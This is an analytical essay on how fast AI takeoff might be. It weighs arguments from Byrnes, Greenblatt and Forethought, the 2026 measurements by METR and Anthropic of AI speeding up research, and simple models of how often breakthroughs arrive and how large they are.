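In a reply to Tyre around 2025, Greenblatt gave rough odds of 10% that a big algorithmic breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. Greenblatt gave about 40%, with considerable uncertainty, to a milder case in which very powerful AI emerges when a shift in methods less than a year old has made progress much faster, perhaps for a short time. If the two cases don't overlap, that leaves about a 50% chance of a takeoff without any such recent shift.

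Tyre's argument still carries substantial weight under these odds. There is an even chance that a new idea plays a large part at the critical moment, but only a one in ten chance that it also leaves almost no time to react. In the 40% case, takeoff could still be too fast for a government that needs a year to pass a law.

Greenblatt was more sceptical of the basement version. In June 2025, Greenblatt put the chance at about 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. The estimate excluded cases where other developers were deliberately holding back. So Greenblatt thought a sudden leap, if it happened, would more likely come from a large company or take slightly longer. Greenblatt also considered the enormous investment in AI modest evidence against the small-team view, which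 had given no reason to expect such spending.

Byrnes's main counter-reply is that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck. It would have to let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what would do that. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, since the first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match the best people, and researchers would take a while to close that gap. Byrnes answered that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail, so once somebody understood the broad outline, engineers could look up the remaining tricks.

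LLMs have improved through a long series of refinements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has halved every six to eight months. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that this record is a poor guide to brain-like AI because the gains depend on features peculiar to LLMs, such as their need for huge amounts of data and computing. He could be right, but then the record doesn't support a fast takeoff either. His case rests on his theory of the brain, and much of his evidence for that theory is still open to interpretation.

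### What the models of 2026 change

The case that no breakthrough is missing has become stronger since Byrnes wrote his original essay. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a reader pointed out that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had made advanced mathematics, programming and the use of software tools possible, all far beyond GPT-4. Someone observing GPT-4 could easily have concluded that those abilities required a new paradigm. The AI Futures Project also forecast in November 2026 that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, which would leave little time to find a wholly new kind of AI first.

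*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the opposite answer. Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning might provide only 0.01% of the information in a model even if it used half of the training compute. He thinks reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among methods it has already learned from people. In the comments, he wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He was confident that future LLMs could not invent science and technology centuries beyond the human imagination.

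A reader objected that the amount of information is a poor measure of importance, since knowing every bakery's speciality takes a lot of information and matters very little, while better reasoning may take little and matter enormously. Byrnes largely agreed, and he accepted that reinforcement learning makes a huge practical difference. He still claimed that models have not built a large new body of knowledge the way AlphaZero did when it overtook centuries of human chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. When mathematicians study an AI's proof, they can usually follow it with ideas they already have. Another reader replied that the same is true of most human discoveries, since mathematicians typically add one small new idea to familiar ones.

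Byrnes predicted in the 2025 essay that LLMs would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a programming library or a search engine. But by the summer of 2026 LLMs had produced new mathematical results, which search engines don't do. One was on the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can lie one unit apart, and another was on the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. Byrnes added that mathematicians were still a little puzzled about how the LLMs had reached the Jacobian result because, as far as he knew, nobody had released the models' reasoning.

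Mathematics is also where LLMs should do best on Byrnes's own account, because they have a vast human literature to imitate and a computer can check their proofs. Success there is weaker evidence that they could run a company for years or found a new science, tasks where nobody can score each attempt automatically. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to predict from the supposed limit what LLMs will fail to do. Until he can, each new success will make the limit look narrower but won't refute it.

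The abilities of current models therefore make it less likely that an ingredient is missing, but if one is, they would make its arrival more abrupt. Every improvement in knowledge, memory and speed adds to the abilities that Tyre's first complete system would start with. In the invented calculation above, doubling a model's speed score to 100 would halve the learning score at which the system equals a human expert. Better LLMs also raise the standard that a rival paradigm must meet before anyone notices it, so it would be closer to superintelligence by then.

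The jump would still come after plenty of warning. In 2026 Tyre gave about a 25% chance to a decade that feels like a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever. AI would keep improving and transform one industry after another, as it had already transformed software engineering. If the missing idea arrived at the end of such a decade, the takeoff would count as gradual, because weaker AI would already have changed the economy, but it would end with a very large jump.

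Several readers proposed dates for judging whether AI needs a new breakthrough. One expected growth in AI computing to slow to about a third of its current rate after 2028 to 2030, as money and factory capacity ran short. If AI still could not improve itself very quickly by 2029 to 2032, steady scaling would look less promising and a new idea would matter more. Another reader would see strong evidence that a new paradigm is needed if LLMs have not automated AI research by 2030 to 2032. If LLMs do automate it before then, they could look for the missing ingredient themselves. Byrnes doubts that they will find it, but says his concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

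## The view that automated AI research sets the speed of takeoff

The speed of takeoff may depend less on how often people have made breakthroughs than on how much AI multiplies research. Suppose human researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding some important idea. If AI does ten times as much research of the same quality, the chance rises to about 65% a year, and small improvements also come ten times as often. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to the years after AI takes over research. Progress could be smooth and still fit a decade of advances into one year. If AI needed a new paradigm, automated researchers would be looking for that too.

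### When the loop speeds up

The main model behind this view comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The model starts when AI can do every task in AI research and assumes nobody adds chips after that. In 2025, the computing power used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be slow. If each copy worked thousands of times slower than an expert, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. But better software would soon reduce the computing power each copy needs. Forethought's rough guess was that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, would start doubling every month or two.

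Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covers more of the economy. In that model, AI can do more kinds of work as it is trained with more effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI then helps to design chips, write better software and earn money for larger training runs, all of which increase effective compute further. The 2025 model leaves out the chips and the money, and tests whether software improvements alone could sustain this feedback loop.

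The simplest version of this view has AIs that each write one research paper a month. A single AI writes two papers, which double software efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, the speed in theory becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

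Suppose software efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, where *r* is the returns to research. Doubling efficiency then means multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. If the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, research goes twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

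With an *r* of 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the next three take 21, 15 and 11 days. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so the next three take 40, 54 and 73 days.

| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 296 days | 4.4 years |
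| *r* = 1 | equally long | 150 days | 300 days |
| *r* = 2 | 0.71 times as long | 84 days | 99 days |

The rows start close together and diverge in the later doublings. Even when the loop fizzles, software improves 32-fold in under ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with what leading AI companies gained in a year around 2025 from better software and more hardware combined.

*r* could not stay at 2 forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and at that limit *r* would be 0. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to be only slightly above the level of the first automated researchers, since humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

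### How large r might be

To estimate *r*, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and according to Forethought, the central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Its preliminary work suggested that *r* was at least as high for LLMs as for image recognition.

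These numbers mostly support an *r* above 1, but they measure something slightly different from what the model uses. The image recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, because it doesn't reflect how good they are.

Forethought then made several large adjustments by judgement. Better tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. Efficiency figures also leave out entirely new abilities, which might double it again. These adjustments gave a range of about 1 to 4. Holding the number of chips fixed lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, which covers both a fizzle and an explosion. Forethought still considered an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody deliberately prevented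 it.

Falling research productivity across science is not enough to refute this view, because the model already assumes that each doubling is harder than the last. Productivity would have to fall fast enough to outweigh a workforce that doubles at the same time.

### Why faster engineering adds less than it seems

All this concerns AI that can do the whole job of AI research. Until AI can do that, it speeds up only some parts of the research, and overall progress speeds up much less than those parts do.

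In 2025, Greenblatt estimated the effect of AI that could finish, half of the time, self-contained engineering tasks that would take a person at an AI company up to eight hours. Greenblatt guessed that such AI would make engineers about twice as fast. Engineering is most but not all of the human work in AI research, so Greenblatt raised 2 to the power 0.7, which makes the whole workforce about 1.6 times as fast. Research also needs computing for experiments, so raising 1.6 to the power 0.6 makes research about 1.34 times as fast. At most 65% of AI progress came from research and the rest came from bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast (1 + 0.65 × 0.34). Greenblatt called these assumptions generous and thought 1.15 more likely. Even if engineers were four times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

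The effect grows as AI improves, and Greenblatt described this with a simple equation:

d*Y*/d*t* = 1 + 0.05 × 52^(*Y*/5)

Here *t* is the number of calendar years since 2025, and *Y* is the number of years that the progress made in that time would have taken at the field's old pace. At first, AI makes progress 1.05 times as fast. After five years' worth of progress, the multiplier is 3.6, and Greenblatt assumed that AI would by then be a superhuman coder, better at programming than the best human engineers.

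Solving the equation gives a speed-up of 1.15x after 1.3 years, 1.3x after two years and 2x after about three. The superhuman coder arrives after roughly three and a half years instead of five. Most of the acceleration comes in the last year, so a forecaster who accepts this equation should expect a long period in which AI visibly changes engineers' work without speeding up AI progress much.

### The shortage of computing power

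The best argument against a software explosion is that research depends on experiments, and that extra thinking is a poor substitute for them. A million new researchers can't run a million new experiments without more chips. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of research time, making everything else instantaneous makes research only four times as fast.

The historical estimates of *r* may hide this problem, because computing power grew very quickly during the years they cover. More chips may have produced many of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers. New chips also let researchers try methods at scales nobody had explored, where easy discoveries remained. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy discoveries would run out.

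If doubling the workforce raises research output by a factor of only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, as in Greenblatt's figures, each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.6) times as long as the last. The loop then accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.67. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition is high enough for an explosion in the simple model, but under this assumption progress would gradually slow, with each doubling taking 8% longer than the last.

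The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If someone finds a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can experiment at that scale. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as quickly as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the number of experiments doubles as often as the number of researchers, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. This reply holds only if experiments of a fixed size stay useful. If researchers must always test ideas on the largest models, more efficient training leads to larger models instead of more experiments.

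Forethought argues that small experiments can often stand in for large ones, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than choosing between new ones, and many past improvements helped more at large scale, which makes small tests less reliable. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear, or work on prompting and tools, which take little computing power. One of Greenblatt's readers objected more broadly to bottleneck arguments, saying that people with more resources take on problems that were previously impractical instead of just finishing the old ones sooner.

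Attempts to measure the trade-off have not settled it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two economic models to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the first, researchers and computing could replace each other fairly easily, but in the second, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, they could not. Which economic model is right depends on the same question about the size of useful experiments.

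OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So they were more willing to lose people than chips, as one would expect if computing was the scarcer resource. Losing 30% of its computing should reduce a team's output by no more than about 30%, unless some projects need a minimum amount of computing to work at all. This suggests that the typical researcher thought agents made the team at most 1.4 times as productive.

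Training time is a separate obstacle, because the most powerful models take months to train and each generation of AI may be able to design only a slightly better successor. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but probably not to stop it, since companies can use part of each efficiency gain to make the next training run shorter. If methods become 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time.

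### What AI did inside companies in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its family of models, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it would be too high if they overrate Claude's part in the work. The share also doesn't measure speed. If AI leads the easiest quarter of the work while everyone still waits for people to do the hardest part, progress may hardly accelerate.

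OpenAI instead estimated how often its agents finished research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This unevenness matters because people still have to do the work that agents get wrong.

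Companies also count code, which is easier to measure, though the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Staff estimates are even larger. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. The answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, treated them as very weak evidence. Two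 of METR's reasons were that people put little effort into their answers and that a faster employee does not mean an equally faster company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR had good grounds for caution. In its 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used early 2025 models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer ones probably do speed programmers up. But the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

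In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before being able to do all of the work. Six months later, METR published evidence that AI was accelerating research in this way.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Unlike the polls, their main measurement was based on test results. Anthropic combines many test scores into a single index of model capability, and METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on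 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though given other uncertainties the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a large research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it by October 2026. Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers and still made few contributions entirely on its own.

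The 80% figure is the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind this number. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much." In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much."

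The acceleration is easier to check, but the evidence for it depends heavily on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change in the rate. The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may overstate how much AI is improving at other tasks.

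A similar acceleration has happened before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index, on which Anthropic's is modeled, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the doubling METR found is in addition to this earlier speedup. But the earlier speedup shows that a change of method can nearly double the pace for well over a year, which makes it harder to rule out a breakthrough as the main cause this time.

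METR saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or research ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. That counts against the bottleneck argument in the short run, though METR was not confident in the conclusion and had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the project. The finding also doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips, since Anthropic's supply was growing.

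### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues said that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. As recently as August, the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly.

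It forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This is, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. Different methods gave different dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
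| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend how much AI speeds up research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only the versions that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth is then slower than in a typical version that matches only the November figure. Most of the methods use measurements from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. An error in those measurements could move several dates at once.

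The update also implies a short takeoff. It forecasts the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On this forecast, there is a good chance that the second milestone will follow the first within months. The update also cites a simple model by Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can sustain the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

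Greenblatt's equation is an independent way to gauge how surprising 2026 was. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The equation does not reach 1.7 until 2028, about 2.7 years after its start, so if the AI Futures Project is right, the acceleration came about a year and a half earlier than the equation predicts. If we shift the equation to reach 1.7 in November 2026 and change nothing else, the superhuman coder arrives about eight and a half months after that, in the summer of 2027.

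That calculation assumes that a given speed-up always goes with the same level of ability. OpenAI's figures suggest it may not. Its agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, less than the 50% in Greenblatt's example. Yet the estimated speed-up at Anthropic was well above what Greenblatt expected from that example. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been better than OpenAI's agents. But if modest abilities can produce a large speed-up, then a large speed-up is weaker evidence that superhuman AI is close.

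Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In data from OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than leading forecasts implied. Naam argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy test questions with definite answers, which are rare in real research. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon do all research alone. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is already speeding up human researchers, because an assistant can save a lot of time without being able to finish a long project.

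Other readers moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Greenblatt had predicted in 2025 that for a period, probably longer than a year, AI would do much of the engineering at AI companies and people would keep wrongly announcing that full automation was only months away. Greenblatt also thought it might be very hard during this period to rule out serious danger from the next training run. The evidence from late 2026 fits such a period about as well as it fits the start of an intelligence explosion.

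### Why a short timeline built on the loop brings a fast takeoff

If a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 depends on AI continuing to accelerate its own development, it also implies faster progress afterwards, since the acceleration would not end at the milestone. The forecast implies little about later progress if it is based only on today's models already seeming close to that level. In Greenblatt's equation, progress is 3.6 times as fast as in 2025 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Even if the pace stopped rising then, another five years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate would take less than 17 months.

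An early date also makes a lasting explosion more likely. Forethought reasons that *r* will fall as software approaches the limits of the chips it runs on, so the sooner AI takes over research, the better the chance that *r* is still above 1.

A forecaster could combine a short timeline of this kind with a slow takeoff by arguing that a shortage of computing will weaken the loop just after it becomes complete. While people do much of the work, extra AI labour helps them make better use of their experiments. Once AI labour is nearly unlimited, experiments could become the only limit on progress. But the shortage would have to be severe to make takeoff slow, because a loop that is losing strength can still run quickly for a while. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of 30 days, software would improve 32-fold in the ten months after AI took over the research.

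## How the frequency and size of breakthroughs shape progress

Automated research would make breakthroughs more frequent, but the speed of AI progress also depends on their size. The average pace of progress is the number of breakthroughs a year multiplied by their average size. Ten a year that each add a tenth of a unit give the same average pace as one a decade that adds ten units. How smooth progress is depends on how unevenly it is divided among breakthroughs, which their average size doesn't capture. In the calculations below, a breakthrough is any advance that adds a countable amount of progress, whether or not it changes the paradigm.

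### A forecast from three numbers

A 2022 forum post, *Question 5*, proposed forecasting AGI by counting breakthroughs in the paradigm sense, such as deep learning, Q-learning (a way of learning from rewards) and the transformer. The forecaster estimates how many more of these breakthroughs are needed before AGI, how long the next one will take, and whether the gaps after that will shrink, grow or stay the same.

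In the post's example, Bob thinks that two breakthroughs remain, that the first is less than three years away, and that the gaps will shrink. AGI comes one gap after the second breakthrough, so his timeline is the sum of three gaps, each shorter than three years, which is less than nine years in total. The post puts his average estimate at about six years, which would fit gaps of 3, 1.9 and 1.1 years.

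The third input affects the result most. All three patterns are possible, according to the post, which compares them to familiar games. A sudoku gets easier as the squares fill up, chess gets harder after the opening, and scoring a goal takes about as long late in a match as early on. The table shows how much the result depends on the pattern if the first gap is exactly three years.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Each gap a third shorter than the last | Equal gaps | Each gap half as long again as the last |
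|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 5 | 8.2 years | 18 years | 62 years |
| 10 | 8.9 years | 33 years | 513 years |

If each gap between breakthroughs is a third shorter than the last, AGI arrives within nine years however many breakthroughs it needs. A forecaster who is confident of that pattern has little need to estimate how many remain. If the gaps grow instead, the arrival date depends heavily on that number.

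The gaps between breakthroughs seem to have shrunk recently. The last four landmarks in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* date from 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, with gaps of seven, five and two years. But the later landmarks may be smaller than the earlier ones, and the method's three inputs don't include size, so it can produce a date for AGI but not an estimate of how sudden the takeoff will be.

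### Faster breakthroughs, slower progress

A commenter on the post gave an example of how counting discoveries can mislead. The first discovery comes after one year and adds one unit of knowledge. The second comes half a year later and adds half a unit, the third comes a third of a year after that and adds a quarter, and so on. The discoveries shrink faster than the gaps between them, so progress slows. It averages one unit a year up to the second discovery, then falls to 0.75 before the third, 0.5 before the fourth and about 0.3 before the fifth. The total never reaches two units, so if AGI needs two and a half, this field will never build it, even though its discoveries keep coming faster.

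The post's author replied that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit would hardly count as a breakthrough. The commenter answered that a cut-off hides the problem until it is too late. If only discoveries of at least a sixteenth of a unit count, an observer would see five breakthroughs, each arriving sooner than the last, and then none. The observer could conclude that the field had stalled, or could lower the cut-off to a thirty-second and draw another chart that shows acceleration.

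The commenter added that the same thing happens more slowly if each discovery is 99% as large as the one before. Progress then speeds up for about the first hundred discoveries, because the gaps between them shrink faster than their sizes do. After that it slows down, and the total can never exceed 100 units. Someone who extrapolated from the early acceleration would therefore overestimate later progress.

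The commenter thought that shrinking discoveries were fairly common in research. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) examined 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 AI tests, with data up to November 2021, and found that improvements shrank more slowly than in the commenter's example. The typical improvement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records so far, so the hundredth would be about a tenth as large as the first. At that rate, the total would grow without limit. The first hundred improvements would add up to nearly 19 times the first one, whereas in the commenter's example the total could never exceed twice the first.

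Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits between records stayed about the same or grew slowly. If researchers were trying ideas at random from a fixed pool, at a steady rate, each wait would instead be about 2.7 times as long as the last, because every new record is harder to beat. But a record on one test is a much smaller advance than a change of paradigm, so we can't tell from their data which of Bob's three patterns is right.

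### The same pace in large and small steps

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of *λ* a year, and each adds *s* units of progress. The average pace is then *λ* × *s* units a year, and the chance of at least one breakthrough in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Each row of the table has a different frequency but the same average pace of one unit a year, so the average progress over three years is always three units. The last column shows the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the three-year total typically falls from that average.

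| Frequency | Size of each | Chance of at least one in three years | Typical variation in three-year progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 10 units | 26% | 183% |
| One a year | 1 unit | 95% | 58% |
| Ten a year | 0.1 units | Almost 100% | 18% |

With ten small breakthroughs a year, about two-thirds of three-year periods would bring between 2.5 and 3.5 units of progress. With one large breakthrough a decade, nearly three-quarters of those periods would bring none, and most of the rest would bring ten units at once. In the second case, someone who watched the field for three years would probably conclude that it had stopped making progress.

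Now suppose AGI is ten units away. The average wait is ten years in both fields. With small steps, there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives between 8.4 and 11.7 years from now, and everyone can see when the field is halfway. With large jumps, however, there is an even chance that AGI arrives within seven years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 30, and nobody sees a halfway system before it arrives.

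Average pace doesn't completely determine the timeline either. If AGI is 11 units away, the field that advances in small steps takes 11 years on average. The other field needs two jumps, which take 20 years on average.

The smoothness of progress also depends on how much breakthroughs vary in size. Suppose ten breakthroughs a year have an average size of 0.1 units, but one in a hundred is worth five units and the rest are worth about 0.05 each. Half of all progress then comes from one large breakthrough per decade, on average. Progress over three years is about 1.5 units without a large breakthrough and about 6.5 with one. The typical variation in three-year progress rises from 18% to 92%, even though the number of breakthroughs and their average size are unchanged.

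### When many advances average out

In late 2025, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs come closer to once a decade than once every couple of years, at least in automating software engineering. Greenblatt expected them to become rarer as AI research grows, because of the law of large numbers. When many independent advances contribute to a year's progress, the lucky ones and the disappointing ones tend to cancel out.

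If a trend-breaking year is one that brings at least twice the average progress, a field that averages four equal advances a year will have one about every 20 years, and a field that averages sixteen will have one about every 3,600 years. Trend-breaking years can become rarer even if the advances don't get smaller. If four times as many researchers make four times as many advances of the same size, the trend becomes four times as steep, and each advance is a smaller share of a year's progress.

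Greenblatt also pointed out that the trend already includes some substantial advances. A new advance has to be much larger than those to break the trend, or several have to arrive together.

The argument depends on the advances being fairly independent, and in AI they often aren't. The transformer improved results on many tasks at once, so a table of records could show dozens of improvements that all came from one idea. The argument also depends on how broadly we define the field. Hundreds of thousands of people may work on AI while only a handful work on the approach that turns out to be the missing piece. Progress in that small area could be very uneven even if AI as a whole had improved smoothly for years.

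### When one advance still dominates

Greenblatt added the caveat that research progress may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large advances are rare but common enough to matter, and one can outweigh a great many ordinary ones. If so, a larger field makes more small advances and also has more chances to find an exceptional one.

The next table compares two invented fields. In one, all advances are the same size. In the other, the largest advance is twice the size of the second-largest, three times the size of the third-largest, and so on.

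| Number of advances | Largest advance's share of progress, equal sizes | Largest advance's share of progress, heavy-tailed sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13% |

When the field grows from 10 advances to 1,000, the largest one's share of total progress falls a hundredfold if all advances are the same size, but by less than a factor of three if their sizes are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the largest of the 1,000 advances still contributes as much as about 134 average ones.

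The evidence on the sizes of real breakthroughs is mixed. The improvements in test records that Erdil and Sevilla studied varied only moderately in size. They estimated that at most about one improvement in fifty would be ten times the recent size. If the small advances in the random-arrival model varied as much as those improvements did, the typical variation over three years would be about 30% instead of 18%, so the advances would still average out fairly well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found far more concentration in language models, attributing 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer.

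A very large breakthrough can also take effect slowly, as Greenblatt expects most big ones to. If a breakthrough adds ten units of progress but takes five years to exploit, it adds two units a year, which people would experience as faster progress rather than a jump. Reasoning models seem to have worked this way. When they appeared in 2024, progress sped up on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*.

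### What each view has to assume

The view that short timelines favour a gradual takeoff holds only if large breakthroughs are rare and AGI is within reach without one. If a large breakthrough comes every decade on average, there is a 74% chance that none arrives in the next three years.

Suppose a large breakthrough would bring AGI at once, and ordinary progress has an 80% chance of reaching it within three years anyway. If AGI arrives in that time, the chance that a large breakthrough has occurred is only about 30%. If ordinary progress instead has a 10% chance of reaching AGI, that rises to 78%. AGI arriving within three years would therefore suggest a gradual takeoff to someone who thinks today's methods are nearly sufficient, but a sudden one to someone who doesn't.

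In late 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance that AI matching Anthropic's description, smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027, and thought this would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough. A once-a-decade breakthrough had about a 14% chance of happening in the 18 months that were left, so the forecast makes sense if many such breakthroughs would not be enough to produce AI that capable. Forecasters reached most of the short timelines of November 2026 by extending measured trends, so those timelines depend less on a large breakthrough.

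The view that one breakthrough is missing holds only if a single advance quickly covers most of the remaining distance. In that case, the frequency of breakthroughs affects when takeoff happens but has little effect on how sudden it is. Byrnes expects such an advance because he thinks intelligence has a simple core. AI Impacts finds arguments of this kind weak, because people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare. For the argument to work, intelligence would have to be unusually simple even compared with other simple inventions.

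Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that a useful idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but neither field had nearly as much money and talent as AI does now.

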